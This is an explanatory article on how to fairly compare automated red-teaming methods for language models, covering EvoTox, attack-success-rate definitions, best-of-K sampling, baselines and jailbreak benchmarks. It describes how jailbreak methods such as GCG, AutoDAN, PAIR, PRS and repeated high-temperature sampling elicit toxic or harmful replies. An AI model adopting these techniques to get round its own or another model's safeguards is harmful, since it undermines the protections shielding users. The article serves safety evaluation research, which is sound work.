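# Comparing automated red-teaming methods with baselines: fair tests, cost, and human checks of the generated prompts

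## What an automated red-teaming comparison consists of

Red teaming means testing a system by acting as its adversary. The term originated in the United States in the 1960s, and in computer security a red team is still a group that attacks an organisation's defences at its request and reports back. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The *glossary of terms* from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, includes harmful or discriminatory outputs among those flaws. Red teaming a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, mostly consists of writing prompts and checking whether the model answers with something its developer meant to prevent, such as abuse or instructions for a crime.

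At first people wrote these prompts by hand, and many still do. They are inventive, but slow and expensive. Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) add in *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, an overview of the field from Capital One, that crowds of hired testers tend to reuse a few templates, so hiring more of them adds little variety. Researchers therefore began using programs to write the prompts, in recent years mostly other language models.

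Automation also changed what red teams report. Human teams typically report examples, which prove that particular failures can happen. Automated methods send thousands of prompts and report a failure rate, which people use to claim that one model is safer than another or that a new method finds more failures than an older one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft Research argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that many of these comparisons do not support the conclusions drawn from them, either because the two rates measure different things or because they measure the intended thing badly.

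### The loop

Suppose a public library runs a chatbot with instructions not to reveal the endings of detective novels, and wants to know how well the instructions work. The chatbot is the target model. Getting it to name the murderer in one novel is an attack goal, so a list of twenty novels makes twenty goals. The test starts from a seed prompt, such as "How does the book end?" A generator, usually a second language model, rewrites the prompt, perhaps as "What happens in the last chapter?" The target model replies, and a judge decides whether the reply gives the murderer away. The judge can be a person, another language model, or a classifier (a program trained to sort texts into categories). The testing program sends the prompt that came closest back to the generator for another rewrite, and repeats this until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out, perhaps after fifty questions per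 novel.

Purpura and colleagues find that most of the iterative tools they survey repeat the same loop of generation, evaluation and adaptation. The tools differ in how they rewrite prompts, how many candidates they keep at a time and the criteria the judge applies.

If the program extracts the endings of five novels out of twenty, its attack success rate (ASR) is 25%. That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, a simpler or older method tested under the same conditions. If the library had sent the unaltered seed question fifty times per novel and obtained four endings, the program's rewriting would have added only one novel. The ASR also depends on how attempts are counted, since it is much easier to get one slip in fifty replies than in a single reply.

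The judge scores replies during the search to guide it, and also scores the final result. It is better to use a different judge for each, because a search that runs long enough against one judge will find that judge's mistakes as well as the target model's, and the same judge will then count its own mistakes as successes. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found that several earlier papers had scored their methods on the same metric the methods were optimising.

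### EvoTox

EvoTox, which Corbo, Bancale and colleagues introduced in *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025), is a compact version of the loop. It looks for toxic replies, meaning rude or disrespectful text likely to drive people out of a discussion. Its seeds come from HarmfulQA, a collection of about 1,900 questions that could provoke a harmful answer. EvoTox measures only how toxic the reply is, not whether the target model answers the question, so a polite and complete answer to a dangerous question would probably score low.

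The search method is a (1+λ) evolution strategy. The "1" is the current prompt, the parent, and λ is the number of rewrites that compete with it in each generation. Corbo and colleagues set λ to five. One generation then runs as follows:

1. The generator rephrases the parent five times, each time with an instruction to lean towards a different kind of reply: racist, sexist, homophobic, insulting, or toxic in general.
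2. Each rephrasing goes to the target model in a fresh conversation, with no history beyond a standard instruction to be a helpful assistant.
3. The judge scores each reply from 0 to 1.
4. The best-scoring rephrasing becomes the new parent if it at least equals the old parent's score. Otherwise the old parent stays.

Ten generations of five tests each use the whole budget of fifty tests. Corbo and colleagues chose ten generations because the average score in trial runs had almost stopped rising by then, with gains below 0.01.

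EvoTox uses Perspective as its judge. Perspective is a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that returns six scores, for severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit content. The search tries to raise the highest of these, f(x) = max(s₁, …, s₆), where s₁ to s₆ are the scores of the reply to a prompt x. Corbo and colleagues read a score as the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic, so 0.8 does not mean twice as toxic as 0.4. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective stays in service only until December 31, 2026, and after that nobody will be able to rerun the experiment as published. In later work in the same line, Shelar and Desell (2025) still used Perspective in *ToxSearch* to steer an evolutionary search that keeps many prompts instead of one, but Shelar and Desell (2026) used OpenAI's moderation tool in *Incremental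 Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*.

EvoTox has four versions. The plain version works as described above. The second also tells the generator how toxic the last reply was. The third adds a technique called gaslighting, which halves any score above 0.35 so that the search does not settle too early on one promising prompt. The fourth adds a history of the previous five rewrites. The first three versions have about the same average score, though the second and third reach higher maximum scores than the plain version. The fourth usually scores worse, perhaps because the longer context distracts the generator.

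Corbo and colleagues tested four target models with safety training: Mistral (7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model), Llama 3 (8 billion), Vicuna (13 billion) and DeepSeek V3 (671 billion). In some sessions, each target was its own generator, rewriting the prompts used to test it. In others, the generator was Vicuna or a variant of Vicuna without safety training, for a total of eleven pairings. The variant without safety training produced significantly higher scores than the targets did as their own generators, but larger generators were not reliably better. A search method's apparent strength can therefore come partly from the strength or permissiveness of its generator.

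Against EvoTox they set five baselines:

- random draws from HarmfulQA, the same pool that supplies EvoTox's seeds;
- AdvBench, a set of about 1,000 harmful requests;
- MaliciousInstruct, 100 malicious instructions covering ten kinds of intent;
- 80 ready-made jailbreak templates, texts that people wrote to get a model to drop its restrictions;
- AutoDAN, an evolutionary method that breeds new jailbreak prompts automatically.

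AutoDAN needs the probabilities that the target model assigns to each next word. Corbo and colleagues treated DeepSeek V3 as a closed commercial model and used it only through its public interface, so they could not run AutoDAN on it.

The EvoTox study examines how effective the method is, how much running time it needs, which of five kinds of rewriting wins most often, how fluent the prompts are, and whether people rate the replies as toxic as the classifier's scores indicate. If all five kinds of rewriting worked equally well, each would win 20% of the time. Racist rewrites won about 32% of the time and homophobic ones about 30% on the models where they did best, while generic rewrites never exceeded about 15%.

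For the first question, Corbo and colleagues repeated every test session 100 times and compared the highest toxicity score from each session. Taking the highest of fifty scores raises any method's result, because the target models answer partly at random and one unusually toxic reply is enough, but the baselines were scored the same way. Every version of EvoTox scored significantly higher than every baseline on all eleven pairings. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the two methods were equal, was always below 0.0001. The effect size, Vargha and Delaney's Â, was always above 0.9. It is the chance that a randomly picked EvoTox session beats a randomly picked baseline session, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that neither method tends to score higher, and Corbo and colleagues count 0.71 or above as large.

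The result is lopsided and chance does not explain it, but it supports a narrower claim than "EvoTox is the stronger attack". Â measures how often one method wins, not by how much. On some pairings the jailbreak templates reached higher peak scores than EvoTox, though their average was far lower, so a tester looking for the single worst reply might want to keep them. Perspective scores were also used both to guide EvoTox's search and to evaluate its results, whereas AutoDAN searches for prompts that make the target model comply, regardless of toxicity. When Corbo and colleagues counted refusals instead, by looking for stock phrases of apology, AutoDAN had the lowest refusal rate of all the methods. Ranking the methods by compliance could therefore have produced a different order from the same sessions.

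### Three claims and their evidence

Papers that introduce automated red-teaming methods usually claim, as Corbo and colleagues do, that the new method is stronger than the old ones, costs little extra, and produces prompts that look as if a person had written them.

To show that a method is stronger, its makers must measure the same quantity for every method, on the same targets and with equal budgets, using a judge whose mistakes do not favour one side. They also need enough runs to rule out luck, and even a careful comparison may end without a winner. Shelar and Desell (2026) compared two ways of grouping similar prompts during an evolutionary search, with ten runs of 2,000 tests for each configuration. One way had the higher median score, but the range of plausible differences included zero, so they concluded that the advantage was not reliable.

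The claim about overhead should account for all the work a method does. EvoTox's budget of fifty counts only the prompts that reach the target model. Its generator must also produce fifty rewrites, a step that random draws from a list don't require, and Corbo and colleagues count this work separately, as running time. Whether an overhead is small also depends on what the baseline would have found with the same extra time.

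"Human-like" covers both fluency, which is how easily a text reads, and realism, which is how closely a prompt resembles what a user in that situation would write. Corbo and colleagues use both words to describe their test, but they asked raters how easy and clear the prompts were to read. A prompt can read well and still be something no user would type into a chatbot, so people who know the users have to judge its realism.

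### Standard benchmarks and their limits

By early 2024, researchers could not reliably compare results across papers. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine incompatible evaluation set-ups. They also showed that a neglected setting, the maximum length of the target model's reply, could change an ASR based on simple phrase-matching by up to 30%. Their HarmBench fixed that length at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), supplied 510 harmful behaviours as common goals along with a purpose-trained judge, and ran 18 methods against 33 models and defences. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) followed two months later with 100 harmful behaviours, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic to expose models that refuse too readily. It also fixed a common judge, required a statement of how much access an attacker has to the target model, and kept a public archive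 of prompts with a leaderboard.

These benchmarks removed much accidental variation, but their results are still not always comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues single out both in arguing that a standard set-up "is not enough". Even a judge available to everyone can make more mistakes on one model's replies than on another's, or on the odd replies that one attack provokes. They reinterpret the HarmBench finding about length in this way. Extra words at the end of a harmful reply rarely make it harmless, so if the measured ASR falls as replies get longer, the judge's error rate is probably changing with length. Fixing the length keeps that error constant but does not remove it.

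MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, published its own jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) also object that earlier benchmarks judge even the unattacked model by a definition of harm written for the attack study itself, so the results can't be compared with any independent safety test. Earlier benchmarks also choose attacks and types of harm without a shared scheme, so nobody can tell how much any two of them overlap. Most publish their prompts and judges, which Chao and colleagues had insisted on so that others could reproduce results. But a developer can train a model on open prompts, and an attacker can tune a method to an open judge, which raises the score without making the model safer or the attack more effective.

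MLCommons keeps the attack prompts private, gives auditors controlled access, and scores each model with and without attacks by the rules of an existing safety benchmark. Across eight models, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% on plain prompts to 18.65% under attack. Three of the larger models produced fewer unsafe replies under attack, and Maple and colleagues could not tell whether this was real robustness, a failure to understand the altered prompts, or an error by the automated judge. The judge tended to mark safe replies as unsafe, and its error rate was still above their target. They are therefore withholding each model's results for individual types of harm until they can publish them with margins of error.

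## Deciding which number to compare

Suppose a new attack on a model achieves 65% of its attack goals, while an older attack achieves 40%. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. The difference is a fact about the patients in the trial, but doctors use the percentages to estimate the chance of surviving three years under each treatment across everyone who might receive it. They can't observe that chance directly. The quantity being estimated is called the estimand. Three-year survival leaves out side effects and cost, so a higher chance of survival isn't enough to call the new treatment better.

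An ASR is an estimate too. Its estimand is the probability that an attack achieves a goal. That probability is defined only once someone specifies what counts as success, which population of goals the test goals represent, and the attack conditions (the attacker's knowledge of the target model, the number of attempts, and the model's settings). Changing any of these changes the estimand, even if the target model stays the same. The library in the earlier example could raise its chatbot's 25% by counting broad hints as giveaways, or by replacing obscure novels with famous ones.

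Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two ASRs can be compared if their estimands are comparable (conceptual coherence) and each ASR measures its own estimand accurately (measurement validity). A trial that compared two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one would lack conceptual coherence. Enrolling more patients would not fix this, and neither would a significance test, which only checks whether chance could explain the gap. Measurement validity fails if the judge makes more mistakes on one method's replies than on another's. *Red Teaming*, an earlier workshop version of the argument, made the stronger claim that ASRs generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems.

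A precise success criterion isn't enough either, because it can have nothing to do with safety. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example "The reply contains the word 'hibiscus'."

### Several rates under one name

Papers use "attack success rate" for several quantities. In the formulas below, g is a goal drawn at random from the population of goals, and s is 1 if an attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. T is a set of ready-made attacks, such as jailbreak templates, and t is one of them. P is a probability over the choice of goal and the randomness in the target model's replies.

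| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot ASR | P[s(g) = 1] | How often does a single attempt succeed? |
| Best-of-K ASR | P[max(s₁(g), …, s_K(g)) = 1] | How often does at least one of K attempts succeed? |
| Best attack for each goal | P[max over t in T of s(t, g) = 1] | For what share of goals does at least one attack in the set work? |
| Best single universal attack | max over t in T of P[s(t, g) = 1] | How often does the best attack in the set work if it has to serve for every goal? |

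The last two formulas contain the same symbols in a different order, but they can give very different results. If the library tries three question templates on its twenty novels, and each template reveals the endings of a different five, the best single template scores 25%. Counting every novel for which any template works gives 75%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that well-known papers use the label "Top-1" for both measures. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), on a tool that writes test prompts in the voice of invented characters, uses another definition, dividing successful attacks by attempted attacks. Ten successes on one goal then count ten times instead of once, as they would in a rate over goals.

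The best single attack shows what an adversary with one good template could do. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a developer defending a model needs to know every prompt that some variant of an attack can get through. In its tests of two families of attack, the best single configuration failed on some prompts that other configurations got through, so a developer who patched only against that configuration would have left the model vulnerable to those prompts.

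An attack's success rate also depends on whether the attacker tuned the attack on the goals used to score it. If an attacker tests a hundred worthless templates on the same twenty goals, and each template succeeds on 10% of goals in general, the best one has roughly a two-in-three chance of scoring 30% or more by luck, assuming independent results. On twenty new goals, it would drop back to about 10%. Chouldechova and colleagues call the measurement on the tuning goals "in-sample" and the measurement on new goals "transfer". Papers also use "transfer" for an attack developed on one model and tried on another, so a careful report specifies whether the goals or the model was new.

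EvoTox's results are in-sample because it reports the score its search reached on the target model in each session. This is reasonable for measuring what a tester can find in fifty tests. It doesn't show how well the winning prompts would work again, because Corbo and colleagues sampled replies at random and scored each new prompt on only one reply. A high score therefore reflects some mixture of prompt quality and chance.

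### 392 responses against one

The main case that Chouldechova and colleagues examine comes from the paper that introduced Generation Exploitation, a method that samples many replies from a model under varied settings. The paper tested it on Llama 2 13B Chat against GCG, which searches for a string of characters to append to a request. Generation Exploitation scored 0.89 and GCG 0.31, and the paper concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective.

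The two numbers came from very different procedures. For each goal, Generation Exploitation drew eight replies under each of 49 settings, for a total of 392. A scoring program picked the most promising reply, and the judge evaluated that one. GCG ran 500 steps of search for each goal, and then the target model produced a single reply to the final prompt. Generation Exploitation's 0.89 is therefore close to a best-of-392 ASR (letting the judge pick the reply changes the result only modestly), while GCG's 0.31 is a one-shot ASR.

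How much 392 chances are worth follows from a short calculation. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If one attempt succeeds 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 392 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98, without any improvement in the attack. So we can't tell from the published figures which method is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest scoring GCG as a best-of-392 too, using 392 of the 500 intermediate prompts that its search already produces.

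They also reran part of the experiment to find out whether the varied settings had any effect of their own. On the same model, the one-shot ASR stayed at about 0.2 under almost every setting and changed only at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's word choices are), but the best-of-49 ASR rose steadily with temperature. Most of the apparent gain had come from sampling repeatedly under settings that made the replies vary, so repeated sampling of the unaltered request also belongs among the baselines.

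### Why the average chance does not settle it

It may seem odd that best-of-49 rose while the one-shot rate stood still. The explanation is that the one-shot rate is an average over goals, and goals differ. If goal i has a chance pᵢ of succeeding on one attempt, then over n goals

one-shot ASR = (1/n) Σ pᵢ, and best-of-K ASR = (1/n) Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^K].

Two attacks can have the same one-shot ASR of 0.2 but very different best-of-50 ASRs. If every goal has a 0.2 chance of success, the best-of-50 ASR is 1 − 0.8⁵⁰, or more than 0.9999. If a fifth of the goals always succeed and the rest never do, it is still 0.2. For a given average, the best-of-K rate is highest when all goals have the same chance of success and lowest when each goal either always or never succeeds. In the rerun experiment, higher temperatures lowered the chance of success on many goals but raised it on others from practically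 zero to slightly above zero. The average hardly changed, but the small chances added up over 49 tries.

Real attacks fall between the extremes, and where they fall can determine which one does better. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini using 159 HarmBench goals. One randomly alters letters and capitals in the request, and the other uses a model trained to write suffixes. The random alterations did worse on a single attempt but had overtaken the trained model by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, they had achieved 93% of the goals, compared with 75% for the trained model.

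Such results are hard to predict from a small test. If each goal's chance of success is estimated from, say, 100 attempts and put into the formula, a goal with no successes gets an estimated chance of zero and stays at zero however many attempts follow. For the random alterations, this method predicted 77% at 1,000 attempts. Feng and colleagues assume that the chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of goals with no success after N attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where a small α means that many goals have chances close to zero and the success rate rises slowly. Their method predicted 89%. Averaged over twelve combinations of attack, target model and judge, it reduced the error at 1,000 attempts from 12 percentage points to under 2.

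*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains this slow decline. For any single goal, the chance that every attempt so far has failed drops exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over goals drops more slowly because a minority of very hard goals comes to dominate it. The one exception in their data was Llama 3 8B, which had no such minority because attacks achieved every goal within the allotted attempts.

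All these formulas assume independent attempts, but in an iterative tool such as EvoTox, each prompt builds on earlier results. For such methods, the only safe way to find the success rate at each budget of interest is to measure it. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran an iterative rewriting method with five parallel searches of up to five rounds each, which achieved 64% of 50 goals on Vicuna. A fixed science-fiction template with one reply per goal achieved 32%. When they cut the rewriting to a single search of up to five rounds and gave the template five replies, the rewriting fell to 16% and the template rose to 66%. They ran each version once and changed the number of searches along with the number of replies, so the size of the change is uncertain. Still, the two set-ups gave opposite rankings, and reporting a curve over several budgets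 avoids relying on just one of them.

### Scores instead of successes

EvoTox reports a toxicity score between 0 and 1 where other methods report success or failure, but more attempts also tend to raise the highest score. If F(x) is the chance that one reply scores at most x, the chance that the highest of K independent replies scores at most x is F(x)^K, which shrinks as K grows. If 2% of a model's replies score above 0.8, for example, fifty replies have a 64% chance of including at least one such reply. The highest score from fifty tests is therefore not comparable with the highest from five hundred, or with an average.

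The EvoTox comparison gave every method fifty tests and estimates the worst reply a tester can expect from a session of that length. A company that wants to know how often ordinary customers will receive an insulting reply needs the average over typical conversations, and EvoTox's results provide little information about that average.

Turning scores into successes requires a threshold, which can matter as much as K. If half of all goals score 0.9 and half score 0.1, the mean is 0.5 and half the goals pass a threshold of 0.5. If every goal scores 0.49, the mean is almost the same but none pass. In trial runs, EvoTox's scores levelled off at an average of about 0.35. A study that treated only scores above 0.5 as toxic would have recorded failure in many sessions where the search had made the replies steadily more toxic. Corbo and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the scores themselves.

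### Refusal and toxicity

AutoDAN could have both the lowest refusal rate in the EvoTox experiments and low toxicity scores because the two measures are calculated differently. The refusal rate is an average over all attempts, the share of prompts that the target model declined, whereas the toxicity result uses only the worst reply in a session. The success criteria also differ, and each method leads on the criterion its search was built to improve.

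Neither criterion suits every purpose. Nguyen and colleagues point out that with harassment the text itself may be the harm, whereas help with a crime may have to be correct and usable to do damage. Measuring toxicity therefore suits risks like harassment but misses much of the risk from harmful help. EvoTox's seed prompts, and the AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct requests it is compared with, include many that seek such help, such as a seed about getting past firewalls. Corbo and colleagues' results are good evidence that EvoTox draws out more toxic language than those prompt sets do, but much weaker evidence about harmful help.

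The absence of a refusal is also a poor measure of harmful help. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. Measured by the absence of stock refusal phrases, it succeeded in 96.0% of cases and ranked first of eight attacks. When another language model scored the replies for how specific and convincing they were, the figure was 2.7% and the attack ranked last. Errors in either measure may explain some of that gap. But Nguyen and colleagues also read the 50 final replies selected from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, neither refusing it nor giving any help.

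### Which goals count

The goals in a test are meant to represent a larger population, such as all the requests that a company's policy forbids, but they may do so badly. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study of 17 attack methods that used 160 "harmful" prompts written for the study, ten for each of 16 categories of forbidden use. Without any attack, these prompts succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat and 52% on Vicuna 7B. In some categories the success rate was 80% or more.

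Many of the prompts were innocuous, so the results don't necessarily show that the models were unsafe. One prompt in the adult content category asked for tips on using dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten prompts on political activities and judged that a helpful answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one, be borderline for seven and be clearly fine for two. Prompts repeatedly asked whether the model *could* do something forbidden, such as write campaign materials, without giving it enough detail to do so. The study had reported a success rate above 80% for the political category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as a failure of OpenAI's safeguards.

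Such prompts also make the differences between attacks look smaller. Suppose 40% of the goals are harmless and every method achieves them. Two methods that achieve 20% and 50% of the harmful goals would then have ASRs of 52% and 70%, so a method that is two and a half times as effective looks only about a third better. Reading through the goals, or at least those that succeed without any attack, is a quick way to find the harmless ones.

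Comparisons between categories of risk need even more caution. Suppose a model fails on 60% of the fraud prompts and 30% of the hate speech prompts. The model may be weaker on fraud, or the fraud prompts may have been written to be harder to handle safely. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to setting a beginner's exam in one subject and a graduate exam in another. If both sets are samples of what people ask a deployed system, the two rates describe how often each kind of failure occurs in use, but they still do not show that the model is inherently weaker in one area.

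EvoTox's finding about kinds of rewriting has the same limit. Corbo and colleagues interpret the frequent wins of racist and homophobic rewrites as showing the models' most common weaknesses. Those rewrites may also win often because the generator is better at writing them, or because the Perspective classifier gives higher scores to the replies they produce. An overall ASR has a similar problem because it depends on how many goals of each kind the test contains. Averaging over goals and averaging over categories can give different results when the categories differ in size.

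### Measuring variety

A method that breaks a model fifty times with the same trick has found only one weakness. ASR does not reflect this repetition, so many papers also measure variety. The simplest measures compare the wording of prompts. Both *PersonaTeaming* papers use 1 − Self-BLEU, where Self-BLEU is the average overlap in words between a method's prompts. Paraphrases of a single idea can score well on this measure.

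Other measures use an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Diversity is then the average distance between all pairs of prompts, usually the cosine distance, 1 − cos(a, b), where a and b are the embeddings of two prompts. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) computes this average separately for each goal, so that prompts don't look diverse just because their goals differ. It then divides the result by the same figure for the untrained generator. In one training run, this ratio was still 0.98 after nine updates but had fallen to 0.64 after 24. A generator could also lose variety because it has stopped working, so the study counts a narrowing as harmful only if the attacks still succeed. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) cautions that the embeddings of two prompts can be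 far apart even when the prompts don't differ in style of attack or type of risk.

Coverage deals with that directly by counting categories. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, define it as the share of categories in which at least one prompt scores above a threshold:

coverage = (number of categories with at least one success) / (number of categories).

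The full method found 47 vulnerabilities across all six categories. Without the requirement to cover categories, it still found 44, but in only two of the six, a difference in coverage that a count of findings doesn't show.

One success is enough to cover a category, so 42 findings in one category and one in each of two others give the same coverage as an even spread over all three. *ASPIRE* (2026), on a red-teaming tool for AI agents, therefore measures how evenly confirmed failures are spread. One of its measures is the Gini–Simpson index, 1 − Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of failures in category k. The index is the probability that two failures picked at random belong to different categories. An even split over two categories gives 0.5, and one over six gives 0.83.

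Coverage also rises with the number of successes, so a method with more successes will tend to look broader even if it isn't. *AutoPI* (2026), which tests agents with instructions hidden in the material they read, compares methods at an equal number of successes for this reason. It also builds its attacks from a list of techniques and then measures coverage against the same list, which could favour it over methods that don't use the list. As a check, it labels every method's successful attacks by the same procedure, based on their text rather than the intended technique, and adds an embedding measure that doesn't use the list. Any paper that scores variety with its own categories should do something similar.

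Novelty is distance from what was already known, so it depends on which known examples a finding is compared with. Wei and colleagues compare findings with their own seeds and with patterns in public benchmarks. *PersonaTeaming* (2025), an earlier paper on the same tool, measures how varied the differences are between successful prompts and their seeds, or between successful prompts and the most similar failed ones. This comes closer to counting distinct ways of succeeding, since it leaves out whatever a successful prompt shares with one that failed.

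### When no rate is needed

Many red teams would say they look for failures so that a developer can fix them, not to measure anything. One good example is enough for that purpose. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this, and direct their argument at studies that report rates and compare them.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) explains that a reproduced failure shows the model is capable of the behaviour, while no number of clean results can rule that capability out. The paper treats clean results as useful evidence when the harm would be common. If the question is whether a model fails on 1% or 0.5% of prompts, 520 prompts without a failure shift the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3.

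The reply doesn't hold when a paper claims that its method finds *more* failures than another, because that claim compares rates or counts. Even in such a comparison, the method with the highest ASR isn't always the one to use. Kaur considers an attack that succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% of the time against safe ones. If it fails on a new model, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time against both has the same ASR on unsafe models, but a tester would learn nothing from its failure about whether the new model is safe.

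## Choosing baselines and giving them a fair chance

An ASR of 60% is impressive if simpler methods achieve 10%, but not if they achieve 55%. Anyone introducing a new method therefore has an incentive to compare it with weak baselines or to run strong ones carelessly. Even honest researchers can make unfair comparisons, because they spend months improving their own method and often run older ones with the default settings. A fair comparison includes baselines that might outperform the new method and are run with as much care.

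### Kinds of baseline

A baseline is most informative when it differs from the new method in only one way, because that difference then explains any gap in their results. The table shows the main kinds of baseline for the library's chatbot, with the question-rewriting program as the new method.

| Baseline | In the library test | What beating it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt set | Send a published list of spoiler questions | Writing new prompts finds more than reusing old ones |
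| Repeated sampling | Send the unaltered seed question fifty times | The gain does not come only from randomness in the replies |
| Random search | Send fifty rewrites and ignore the scores when writing them | Feedback from the judge helps |
| Earlier automated method | Run an older question-rewriting program | The new program improves on existing ones |
| New method with one part removed (an ablation) | Run the new program without, say, its record of past attempts | The missing part contributes something |
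| Human testers | Ask people to get the endings out of the chatbot | The program finds more than people do |

Fixed prompt sets are the easiest baseline to run and often the easiest to beat. Developers can train a model to refuse published prompts, so a set may become less effective over time. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested attacks that hide instructions in the material an AI agent reads. Against GPT-5 Mini, an automated search succeeded in 75% of cases, but a ready-made attack from their benchmark never succeeded, so almost any competent search would have beaten it.

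Researchers use the term "random search" for several procedures. The version in the table rewrites the seed prompt just as the new method does, but without feedback, so comparing the two isolates the effect of feedback. Corbo and colleagues use the term for drawing questions at random from a list, with no rewriting. Beating that baseline shows that rewriting and feedback help when combined, but not which of them matters.

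Among earlier automated methods, the obvious baseline is the one that the new method extends. Researchers give the same advice in fuzzing, an older way of testing software in which one program (the fuzzer) feeds another thousands of altered inputs to make it crash. Like automated red teaming, fuzzing is a search that depends partly on luck, and its researchers have spent years working out how to compare such searches. In *SoK*, a review of fuzzing research, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) repeat the recommendation to compare a new technique with the fuzzer it builds on, so that any difference comes from the technique and not from the rest of the program.

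### Sending the same prompt fifty times

Repeated sampling needs no generator and almost no programming, yet it can come close to elaborate methods. Chouldechova and colleagues took the 160 prompts from the 17-method study discussed above and sent each one, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat fifty times at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the prompts, the judge counted at least one reply as a success. The study had reported 88% (±4 points) for its best method on this model, also with about fifty attempts per prompt. Many of the others scored much lower, mostly below 60%.

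The 83% and the 88% aren't strictly comparable, because they come from different judges. Chouldechova and colleagues expect the two judges to agree on most replies, but a modest difference between them could erase the five-point gap or double it. A temperature of 2.0 is unusually high. It makes replies erratic, which may make them harder to judge, and people who use a chatbot through its website usually can't change it. Many of the 160 prompts were innocuous, so both figures probably overstate how often the model did something harmful. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and a newer model might be better at resisting an unaltered request.

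The experiment therefore shows that the study's baseline was too weak, but not that repeated sampling is as good as the best method. The baseline used a single reply to each prompt and scored 31%, so the best method appeared to add 57 percentage points. If the judges do agree, sending each prompt fifty times would have gained 52 of those points.

Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that a paper reporting a best-of-K ASR should show that its method beats sampling K replies to the unaltered prompt. They suggest a stronger baseline that makes a small random change to the prompt before each attempt. Neither baseline involves search, so a method that can't beat them has not shown that its search is worth running.

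### Adapting every method to the same rule

Some methods, including GCG, add strings of gibberish to a request. Researchers often discard these methods as impractical because a simple filter would catch their prompts, and prefer methods designed to write fluent ones. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is fair. They held five methods to the same fluency limit, which was loose enough to let through 99.9% of ordinary text. They measured fluency with a form of perplexity based on how rare a prompt's pairs of neighbouring tokens are in ordinary text.

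The limit blocked nearly all the prompts from the unmodified versions of GCG and PRS. PRS makes random changes to a string of characters and keeps those that help. Comparing the methods in this form would have put both at the bottom. Boreiko and colleagues instead changed each method to search only among prompts within the limit. They tried several adaptations of each method and reported the best. Their first adaptations of PRS were weak, and they settled on a better one after talking to PRS's creators.

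The averages below cover ten target models and 300 HarmBench goals. PAIR has a language model rewrite the request, and BEAST extends the request with likely next words.

| Method | Designed to be fluent? | ASR without the limit | ASR after adaptation to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | No | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| GCG | No | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| AutoDAN | Yes | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| PAIR | Yes | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| BEAST | Yes | 0.10 | 0.10 |

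PRS and GCG still had the highest averages. PRS's lead is convincing because it holds on all ten models. GCG's lead is less convincing because the adapted AutoDAN did better than the adapted GCG on four of the ten, though two of those differences were only 0.01.

The result also depends on how strict the limit is. In a smaller test with 50 goals on Llama 2 7B, Boreiko and colleagues tightened the limit until it rejected 5% of ordinary text, and PRS then struggled to achieve more than 25% of the goals. None of the three fluent methods had exceeded 5% on that model even under the looser limit. A prompt can also pass the filter without looking like anything a user would write. PAIR's low score may be partly due to its generator, Mixtral 8x7B, given how much the choice of generator affected EvoTox's results.

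Under the same limit, PRS achieves almost nothing unadapted and 82% when adapted. Anyone who adds a new condition to a comparison, such as a fluency limit, a cap on prompt length or a new success criterion, should also adapt the older methods to it. Otherwise the new method wins partly because it is the only one built for that condition.

### The same method in different hands

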